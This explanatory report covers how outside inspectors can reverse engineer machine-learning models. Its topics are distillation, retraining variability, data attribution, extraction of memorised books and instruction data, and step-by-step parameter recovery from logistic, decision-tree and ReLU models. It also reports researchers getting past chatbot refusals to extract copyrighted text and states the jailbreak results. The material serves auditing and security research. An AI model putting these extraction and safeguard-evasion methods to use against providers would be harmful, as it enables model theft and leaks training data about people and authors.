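# Reverse engineering of machine-learning models from their training data and outputs: what an inspector can recover

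## What does it mean to reverse engineer a model, and who would do it?

Reverse engineering a machine-learning model means using its training data or its outputs to work out something its developer has not disclosed. The undisclosed information may be what the model can do, how it reaches its answers, or the numbers inside it. The term comes from engineering, where people take a finished product apart to learn how its makers built it. Taking a model apart is not enough to understand it, because a computer derived its rules from examples and stored them as numbers, billions of them in the larger systems. Even the developer cannot read them the way a programmer reads code. An outsider may therefore get the numbers without understanding the model, or understand it without having them.

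Regulators, auditors, court experts, treaty inspectors and journalists want to check a model, while rival firms want to own one like it. This report calls all of them inspectors, meaning outside parties who get or take access to a model to learn about it. Because they share many methods, a developer who opens a model to an auditor also worries about copying.

### How a model is made

Suppose a lender wants a computer to judge loan applications. Its files list past borrowers, with each one's income, missed payments and whether the borrower repaid. The developer chooses a simple kind of formula, logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a number and adds up the results. Training on the files then yields this model:

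log-odds = −2 + 0.8 x1 − 1.5 x2

Here x1 is yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars and x2 is the number of payments missed in the past year. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment, which are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and the lender approves anyone above zero. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment scores −2 + 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of repayment. Each further $10,000 of income multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and each missed payment divides them by about 4.5. The numbers −2, 0.8 and −1.5 are the model's parameters, or weights.

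Training is the search for those numbers. The computer starts with arbitrary values, applies them to the past borrowers and calculates a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new value = old value − learning rate × gradient. After many steps the loss stops falling, and the developer keeps the resulting values.

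The same procedure, applied to a much longer formula, produces a neural network. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

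The data, the training code, the settings the developer picked (such as the learning rate and the number of layers) and chance together determine a model's weights. Chance enters through the starting values and the order in which the computer draws small batches of data. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained small image classifiers on the same labeled images and found that the resulting models agreed on only about 93% of test images. Fixing the starting values and the batch order raised agreement to just 93.7%, because the chips' arithmetic also varies slightly from run to run.

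The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the additional stages involved in building a large language model. Developers first pre-train a base model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then refine it in post-training by showing it example answers or rewarding good ones. Finally, they build it into a system with a chat interface, filters, web access and other components. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. The distinction matters to anyone questioning a chatbot from outside, because a refusal may look the same whether it comes from the weights, a filter or written instructions that the developer placed ahead of the user's message.

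### What an inspector might recover

The easiest thing to copy is a model's skill at the task, whether or not the copy gives the same answers as the original. A copy that does give the same answers is harder to build, and one that matches the original on every possible input is harder still. Reverse engineering can also aim to recover the model's parameters or its decision logic, meaning which facts count, in which direction, and how heavily. The decision logic may matter more to a court than any copy. Other targets are hidden parts, such as a chatbot's instructions or individual records from the training data.

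Three measures distinguish these goals. Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often a copy gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. A copy Ô is functionally equivalent to the original O if Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x. Accuracy and fidelity can differ even on a set of just five past borrowers.

| Income (x1) | Missed payments (x2) | Outcome | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
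|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | repaid | approve | approve | approve |
| 4 | 1 | repaid | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 2 | 0 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | 1 | defaulted | approve | approve | refuse |
| 3 | 2 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The original model is right about three of the five borrowers. Copy A always matches the original, so it has 100% fidelity but only 60% accuracy. Copy B is right about all five borrowers, so it has 100% accuracy, but it agrees with the original on only three, which gives it 60% fidelity. A lender who wants accurate predictions would choose copy B, but someone investigating why the original turned down the second borrower would learn nothing from copy B.

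The table does not show that copy A can match all five decisions and still be a different function from the original. It could, for example, be a rule that ignores missed payments and approves everyone with an income of $50,000 or more. It would then approve an applicant with $50,000 and three missed payments, whom the original refuses with log-odds of −2.5. An inspector who treated this copy as an explanation of the original would wrongly report that missed payments do not matter to this lender.

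Fidelity is always measured on a chosen set of inputs. The image classifiers that agreed on 93% of ordinary test images agreed on only about 60% of inputs made of random noise. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether a stolen model with high fidelity behaves like its target. Similarly, earlier research on explaining models found that explanations can closely match a model's answers and still mislead, and that a company can construct such explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

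Parameters raise a different difficulty, since many sets of weights compute the same function. In the standard construction, given by Jagielski and colleagues, doubling the weights and constant on a ReLU neuron's input side and halving the weights on its output side leaves the network's answers unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer does too. An inspector who sees only the answers can therefore at best identify a family of interchangeable networks, not the developer's exact weights. Even when an inspector has two sets of weights, checking whether they are equivalent can be difficult. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

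In practice, much less of a language model can be recovered. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them, though some components can be recovered. They treat the theft of training records and of hidden prompts as separate kinds of attack. The distinction matters because a leaked training record may harm the person it describes even if the model stays secret. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also distinguish recovering a model from recovering data through it, but add that success at one helps with the other. For example, someone with a good copy of a model can examine it at leisure for traces of the original's training data.

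### What comes out, and how far in an inspector can see

How much an inspector learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. The loan model could return "approve", a probability of 62%, or the equivalent log-odds, 0.5. Either number shows how far an applicant is from the line between approval and rejection, while "approve" shows only which side the applicant is on. For classifiers that choose among many categories, Jagielski and colleagues list five kinds of output, from least to most detailed: the top label alone, that label with its score, the scores of the few most likely labels, the scores of all labels, and the logits. Logits are the raw numbers the network computes before the final step, the softmax, which converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by the total.

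A language model also produces logits, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software converts them to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ordinary users see only the chosen tokens. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through the problem before giving the final answer. These traces are useful for training another model to reason the same way, and providers have begun to withhold them. Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning of its Claude models to make such training harder, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

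Besides a model's outputs, an inspector might examine its internals and the records of how it was made. Specialists call access black-box if it covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the internals, meaning the weights or at least the activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input). Grey-box access is anything in between, but sources disagree about what it covers and where training data belongs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count raw reasoning traces as black-box and logits as grey-box, and they put information about training data on a separate scale. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use grey-box for the position of a firm that runs someone else's model and holds its logs, prompts and linked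 documents, and they class training data as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A law or contract that promised an inspector "grey-box access" would therefore be open to dispute, so it is safer to list the items the inspector can access.

In practice, access is often incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the instructions that shaped the answers. Some inspectors also bypass the official interface. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that infer a model's properties from its response times or from the power its chip consumes.

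*Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside evaluators' access to the most advanced models as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because a system's answers are concrete evidence about that particular system, unlike a description of how someone built it. Developers have a reason not to grant deeper access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that access to activations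 and gradients makes it easier to recover parameters.

### The inspectors and what each wants

How much access an inspector needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only inputs and outputs. For the loan model, that would mean many applications and the decisions on them, though these records contain applicants' personal data and so raise a privacy problem. Someone assessing what a criminal could do with a stolen language model needs far more access, and one group told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate possession of the architecture and parameters. Authors and artists ask to see the training data so they can check whether their work is in it. A treaty inspector would want to confirm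 a declared fact about a model, while the inspected state would want the inspector to learn nothing else.

What an inspector can recover depends as much on their access to the model as on their purpose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The company that supplied the model can test whether corrupted training examples caused this. The financial firm can search its logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but cannot examine the model itself. A regulator who investigates afterwards with black-box access sees the harmful answers but must infer the cause from the model's behaviour, so the finding is harder to defend in court. Insiders do not see everything, though. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users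 often come across behaviour that controlled testing does not bring out.

A rival wants to copy the model's skill, usually by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published seven months later by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of distilling American models. It lists what they sought, including reasoning traces, software engineering and the ability to act as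 agents, and says they wanted a shorter and cheaper route to a leading model.

A rival of this kind wants accuracy and would rather not copy the teacher's mistakes. A regulator needs fidelity, since its whole case may rest on those mistakes. An attacker doing what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance also needs fidelity, because the attacker searches the copy for inputs that will fool the original. Rivals and regulators therefore respond differently when the developer changes the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider's silent update can leave an investigator unable to reproduce a finding. By Anthropic's account, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

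## How much of a model can be rebuilt from its training data?

An inspector who fears that a provider will alter or withdraw a model could train it again from the training data and examine the result. This would work for the loan model, because the loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest point. Anyone who fits the same formula to the same borrowers arrives at −2, 0.8 and −1.5 wherever the search starts. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat such "convex" problems as the easy case, in which statisticians can even calculate, without retraining, how the result would change if some records were missing. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the training data alone does not determine which one the search reaches.

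### What retraining takes

Training is a chain of small updates. In slightly simplified notation from Ilyas and Engstrom, each update has the form

s(t+1) = h(s(t), g(t))

Here s(t) is the state after t steps, meaning the weights and any running averages the training method keeps, g(t) is the gradient on the batch drawn at that step, and h is the update rule. The data enters only through g. To repeat the training, an inspector needs, besides the data, the architecture, the training code and settings that define h, the starting values s(0), and the order of the batches.

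Even preparing the data involves choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia, a family of small language models. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, therefore produces sequences that appear in no other run, rather than just reordering the same ones.

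Cost also limits what an inspector can rebuild. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models of 410 million parameters because they could not afford larger ones. Few inspectors could pay to repeat the pretraining of a leading model, so most would have to retrain a small model or only the last stages of a large one.

Even the complete training recipe may not be enough to rebuild a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-parameter language model with published data, code and seed and pretrained it twice more from bit-identical starting weights. They gave the original and both reruns the same safety training, then compared which jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) worked on each. By this measure, the reruns resembled the original and each other barely more than models trained from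 different seeds did. The only difference between the two reruns' training was small variations in the chips' arithmetic.

Researchers can make training repeatable by fixing every source of randomness, as Ilyas and Engstrom did in their experiments. But the developer has to do this during the original run, because an inspector cannot do it afterwards. Differences between training runs also complicate any attempt to prove that a declared dataset produced a given model.

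### Equal accuracy, different answers

The five past borrowers in the loan example show why retraining may not reproduce the original model. One rule approves everyone with an income of at least $40,000. Another approves only people with an income of at least $50,000 and no missed payments. Each is right about four of the five borrowers, so a lender choosing by accuracy could pick either, but they give opposite answers on the second and fourth borrowers. More data would rule out many such equally accurate rules, but seldom all of them. In a neural network, the starting values and batch order determine which of the remaining rules training finds.

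In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun gave the name predictive multiplicity to cases where equally good models make conflicting predictions. They studied classification, where a person's outcome may depend on which of these models an institution happened to pick. In 2022 D'Amour and colleagues described a broader problem, underspecification, in which the data and the accuracy target don't determine a single model. The random seed then affects properties that nobody measured when choosing the model, including its biases.

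Language models behave in the same way. The *PolyPythias* collection has ten runs at each of five sizes, all with the same code, settings and source text. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of them at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in the loss during training. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

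κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice science questions, chance-corrected agreement (κ) between models trained from different seeds settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, the models gave the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions. κ had been higher early on, at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, so further training reduced agreement between the models even as each one settled on its own answers.

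These small models get many questions wrong, and some of the disagreement is probably guesswork. Other results fit that explanation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested models from three seeds on a large set of grammatical constructions and found that most scores were stable, with the larger gaps mainly on constructions the models had learned poorly. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared the Pythia reruns on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text counts. The correlation between a rerun and the average of the other reruns of the same size rose from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.94 at 410 million. The data also seems to determine the course of learning more reliably than the size of the changes along the way. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), nine Pythia runs of 160 million parameters were tested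 on a task involving repeated names. Partway through training, all nine fell below chance, but their accuracy at the low point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%.

The problem persists at larger sizes, however. In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues pretrained models on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the safety-training examples, which gave 150 models of one billion parameters. Each model answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past the refusals.

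| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor seed | 0.779 |

Sharing the training data added only 0.032, while sharing the training run added 0.173. Even the 0.811 overstates the influence of the data, because all the models, whatever their origin, refuse the crudest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Models with 150 million and 300 million parameters showed gaps of about the same size.

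A retrained model is a poor guide to the original's particular failures. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs trained from different seeds. The failures are specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Using 50 random prompts, Chang and colleagues picked out the correct run from all 75 in 98% of cases, even after new safety training.

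A retrained model is a better guide to how often a behavior occurs overall than to individual responses. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, though the uncertainty range was 12% to 70%. A regulator could therefore use retraining to test whether a dataset tends to produce unsafe models, but not to show that a particular deployed model fails on a particular prompt.

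### Predicting answers from examples

Data attribution means predicting how one of the model's answers would have changed if the developer had left certain examples out of the training data, which is a narrower task than rebuilding the model. In the loan case, an inspector might ask whether the model would have approved the second borrower if the fourth borrower's default had not been in the files.

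The direct method, datamodels, dates from 2022. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers train the same kind of model many times on different subsets of the data and record each model's output on the same input. They then fit a linear formula with one coefficient per training example, which estimates that example's contribution to the output. Adding up the coefficients of the examples in an untried subset predicts the output of a model trained on it. The drawback is that the method requires training many models.

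Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, replaces most of that retraining with calculus. It gives each training example a weight, normally 1, and treats the model's loss on a test question as a function of those weights. An example's influence is the rate at which the loss changes as its weight changes. MAGIC computes this rate by working backwards through every step of the training run. To predict how removing a set of examples would change the loss, it adds up their influences and reverses the sign.

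There is a limit that no such method can pass if it knows only the data. Write f for the model's actual output, f̂ for the prediction and E for the average over seeds. The expected squared error splits in two:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the scatter between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this scatter by fixing the starting values, the data order and all other randomness, and asking only how that one run would have gone with different data. Whoever does the attribution must be able to repeat the run exactly, so in practice it has to be the developer or an inspector with the developer's full records.

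Under those conditions the predictions are now very good. Researchers score them by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model, and correlating the predicted ranking of the losses with the actual ranking. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The score measures how well a method ranks the effects of different removals, so 0.97 does not mean that MAGIC predicts 97% of the model's answers.

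The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, since each test question takes three to five times as much as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share that computing across many questions by measuring combinations of them. On 500 questions, the exact calculation scored 0.91 for an image classifier and 0.995 for a language model of 92 million parameters. Their best method scored 0.34 and 0.39 with a tenth of the backward passes, and 0.45 and 0.55 with a fifth.

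An inspector would want to know the influence of the pretraining data, but both teams measured only the influence of the fine-tuning data on their language models. They also removed examples at random, whereas a court would more likely ask about everything from one publisher. Accuracy falls as the removed share grows. For Chen and colleagues' image classifier, it dropped from 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data to 0.78 when they removed 5%. *GRASP* (2026) points out that adding up scores for individual examples treats them as independent, which is a poor assumption for pretraining data full of duplicates. Removing two identical articles may change a model a great deal even if removing only one changes almost nothing.

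### Which data says most about the developer's choices

An inspector with limited time has to decide which data to ask for first, and the stages of training use very different amounts. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the amounts for OLMo 2, a language model with a published training set. Pretraining used 22.4 terabytes of text, and a middle stage used 5.14 terabytes of higher-quality text. Later stages used 939,000 instruction examples (requests with model answers), 378,000 preference records, which mark one answer as better than another, and 29,900 reinforcement-learning problems with answers that a program can check. The later stages used to be even smaller. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's early InstructGPT learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations, while developers now often use millions.

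Some people argue, with good reason, that a record from the later stages of training reveals more about a developer's choices than one from pretraining. Someone wrote, generated or selected each instruction example to show how the model should behave, and a preference record shows which answer the developer wanted. A web page, however, may be in the pretraining mix only because no filter removed it. For pretraining, an inspector would probably learn more from the filter's rules than from any number of pages.

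Barbero and colleagues repeated the instruction stage of OLMo 2's training, starting from the seven-billion-parameter base model and using the original examples. Their model scored within one percentage point of the released version on six of eight benchmarks and within three on the other two. The instruction stage used about 1.3 billion tokens, a few thousand times less text than pretraining. This suggests that an inspector who has the base model can recreate the released assistant's average performance from a comparatively small file. But the experiment compared only scores, and models with matching scores can still differ on individual questions.

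The jailbreak results limit what an inspector can infer from that file. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from different public sources, and the pretraining run mattered just as much as before. An inspector can learn from safety examples what the developer meant the model to refuse, but where those refusals fail depends heavily on the pretraining run, which the examples do not describe.

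The later stages of training also don't show what remains in the model from earlier ones. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The base version readily reproduced passages from books, while the instruction-trained version almost never did. After further training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the instruction-trained version regained most of the lost ability to reproduce other authors' books. An inspector who saw only the instruction data and the resulting behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer retained the text of those books.

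On balance, the claim is true of what a developer intended but false for much of what the model can do. It also still rests on reasoning about why the records exist, because none of these experiments measures how much a single record reveals.

### Reading the data back from the model

When a developer withholds the data, an inspector can try to get the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces the text in its output. It proves memorisation if the passage is long enough to rule out coincidence, and the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A failed attempt does not rule out memorisation, because the model may hold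 text that the inspector's prompts do not bring out.

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an inspector need not wait for the text to appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

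p = p1 × p2 × … × p50

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The product is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book.

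They did this for 200 books and 14 models. Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. The table below shows how much of two books lay in passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%.

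| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. An inspector who tested only for *Sandman Slim* might have wrongly cleared all three developers of using it.

Cooper and colleagues also checked for false alarms. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training had ended, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold, and every other passage fell short by many orders of magnitude. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that almost certainly appeared elsewhere in its training data. A match therefore shows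 that the text was in the training data, but not which copy it came from.

Commercial chatbots do not give out such probabilities, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for more, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. From the first *Harry Potter* novel they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the four. The *Harry Potter* results are also not typical, since most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or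 less.

Liu and colleagues reported recovering far more text, but their result is disputed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The measure counts every run of five or more words that matches text anywhere in the book, combining matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt.

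Cooper, who took part in both of the other book studies, objects that a high-quality model will often produce five-word phrases from a book by chance, especially when it generates about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. The summaries used as prompts followed the order of the original sentences and sometimes contained phrases from them, so they may have given the model part of the text it was supposed to recall. Cooper published the critique because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

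The revised paper addresses some of this with two controls, which put chance matches well below the main results, and a breakdown of the matches by length. Where the models had been fine-tuned on a different author, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. The headline percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a typical book the models hold. The evidence is strong for some books, though. GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

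Passages like these can help an inspector trace where a developer got its data. Liu and colleagues found only about 10% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words in two large collections of web text, but 80 of their 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. This is circumstantial evidence that the source was whole books. They also found that the three companies' models reproduced the same books to similar degrees, with correlations of at least 0.90, and took this as a sign of shared training data. That inference is weaker if it rests on the same five-word matches, because all three models could easily produce predictable phrases.

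An inspector can learn little about the rest of a model from the books extracted from it. Zhao and colleagues class the recovery of training data as a form of model extraction because the data is the source of what a model has learned. But the extracted passages come disproportionately from texts that appear many times in the training data. They do not show the proportions of the training mix, the filters the developer applied, or how the model will answer questions about other subjects.

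Instruction data is the exception, because even an imperfect sample of it can be useful. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which developers introduce only in post-training, and let the model write both the request and the reply. Many of the results closely resembled real training examples. The researchers estimate that exact text comparison undercounted the recovered examples at least tenfold, because a changed number or answer option is enough to prevent a match. Another open model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced some reinforcement-learning problems word for word.

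The researchers then trained OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 of these generated examples. It beat the released version on four of the eight benchmarks and came within a percentage point on two more. It scored lower in mathematics (17% against 21%) and much lower in following precise instructions (50% against 66%). This is a form of training on another model's outputs, and it recovers the model's skills better than its individual training examples. Barbero and colleagues could recognise genuine training examples only because OLMo 2's data is public; an inspector without that data could not tell genuine examples from plausible inventions. The method also requires control over the markers that separate speakers' turns, which providers of closed models normally do not give to outsiders.

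## When do a model's answers reveal its exact parameters?

If the loan model returns probabilities, an inspector can recover all its parameters with three queries. Suppose the inspector knows that the lender uses a logistic regression on income and missed payments, but does not know the constant b or the weights w1 and w2. The inspector asks about three invented applicants and converts each probability p to log-odds with ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the last step of the model's calculation.

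| Income (x1) | Missed payments (x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.00 | b = −2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.231 | −1.20 | b + w1 = −1.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.029 | −3.51 | b + w2 = −3.51 |

Subtracting b from the other two log-odds gives w1 = 0.80 and w2 = −1.51. The true value of w2 is −1.5, and the error comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimals. With six decimals, the inspector would recover all three parameters correctly to four decimal places.

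A logistic regression with d features has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 queries suffice, or 785 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Ordinary records can serve as queries. Three of the past borrowers from the earlier example, with incomes of $50,000, $40,000 and $20,000 and zero, one and zero missed payments, would be enough if the lender had kept their probabilities on file. At least one of the three must have missed a payment, because otherwise their scores contain no information about w2.

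The inspector can also check the assumed formula with a fourth query. For an income of $50,000 and one missed payment, the recovered model predicts 62%. If the lender's system returns 70%, the system must be using something else, such as a credit score it looks up itself, and the recovered numbers are wrong.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned this calculation into a general attack on models with a logistic output. They demonstrated their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, which returned confidence scores with their predictions.

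### Decision trees and yes-or-no answers

A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of splits and gives the same score to everyone who ends up in the same final group, or leaf, so there is no formula to solve. Suppose a lender's tree first splits applicants at an income of $30,000, and everyone below that scores 0.20. Above it, applicants with no missed payments score 0.91 and the others 0.55.

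Tramèr and colleagues recover such a tree with a method they call path-finding, which uses the score to recognise the leaf. The inspector starts with an applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed no payments, and gets a score of 0.91. Lowering the income to zero changes the score to 0.20, so the tree must split on income between those two values. The inspector tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the score changes, and repeats until the split is located at $30,000. Adding a missed payment to the original applicant then produces 0.55, a new leaf, and the search starts again from there. It ends when no change to any feature leads to an unknown leaf. Two leaves with the same score would look like one, so the method works best when scores have many digits. The services also made the search easier by accepting incomplete applications, because a tree returns a score from partway down when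 the fact needed for the next split is missing.

If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", the inspector can still search for the boundary between the two. With no missed payments, the original loan model refuses an income of zero and approves one of $100,000. Halving the interval 17 times locates the switch to within a dollar, at $25,000. With one missed payment it comes at $43,750. The log-odds are zero at both points:

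b + 2.5 w1 = 0

b + 4.375 w1 + w2 = 0

So b = −2.5 w1 and w2 = −1.875 w1, which means that one missed payment offsets $18,750 of income. No number of yes-or-no answers would determine w1, because a model with every parameter doubled makes the same decisions. The doubled model would, however, give the applicant with $50,000 and one missed payment a 73% chance of repaying instead of 62%. Yes-or-no answers are enough for a regulator asking how the lender weighs one fact against another, but a regulator checking whether the lender's stated risks are accurate would need the scores.

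Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek developed algorithms of this kind for linear classifiers in 2005 and applied them to spam filters, which reveal only whether a message gets through. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, count that work among the first practical extraction attacks. For more complicated models that return only labels, Tramèr and colleagues instead trained a copy on the model's answers, which they found less effective than solving for the parameters.

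### Recovering a ReLU network from its kinks

Because a ReLU changes only negative sums, which it turns into zero, the function a ReLU network computes consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. The smallest example has one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) + 1

The output stays at 1 below x = 2 and rises by 6 for every unit of x above that. An inspector who sees only outputs can measure the slope at two points and, if the slopes differ, search between them for the point where the slope changes, which is where the neuron switches on. The change in slope, 6, is the product of the weight going into the neuron and the weight coming out.

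With several inputs, the kink also shows how the incoming weights compare. Suppose the neuron computes 0.8x1 − 1.5x2 − 2 and the network multiplies the result by an unknown number a. Where the neuron switches on, the slope along x1 changes by 0.8a and the slope along x2 by −1.5a. Dividing one change by the other removes a and leaves −1.875. The neuron's constant follows from the position of the kink, because the sum there is exactly zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call such inputs critical points and build their whole attack on them. (A service that returns slopes as explanations of its answers would save the inspector part of this work.)

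The kink does not show on which side the neuron is active. The function above can also be written with a neuron that is active below 2:

f(x) = 3 × ReLU(4 − 2x) + 6x − 11

In a larger network, other neurons might supply the extra 6x − 11, so the inspector has to find out which version fits the rest of the network. In the general case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried every combination of signs in a layer. This can take 2ⁿ attempts for n neurons, or 65,536 for 16 neurons and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128.

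Once the first layer is known, the inspector can calculate its outputs for any query and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. The inspector repeats the procedure until only the last layer is left, which is linear, so its parameters can be found by solving equations. The three researchers compare this to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, observes their encrypted forms and works back to the secret key one round at a time. Cipher designers spend years making such attacks hard, but developers design neural networks for accuracy.

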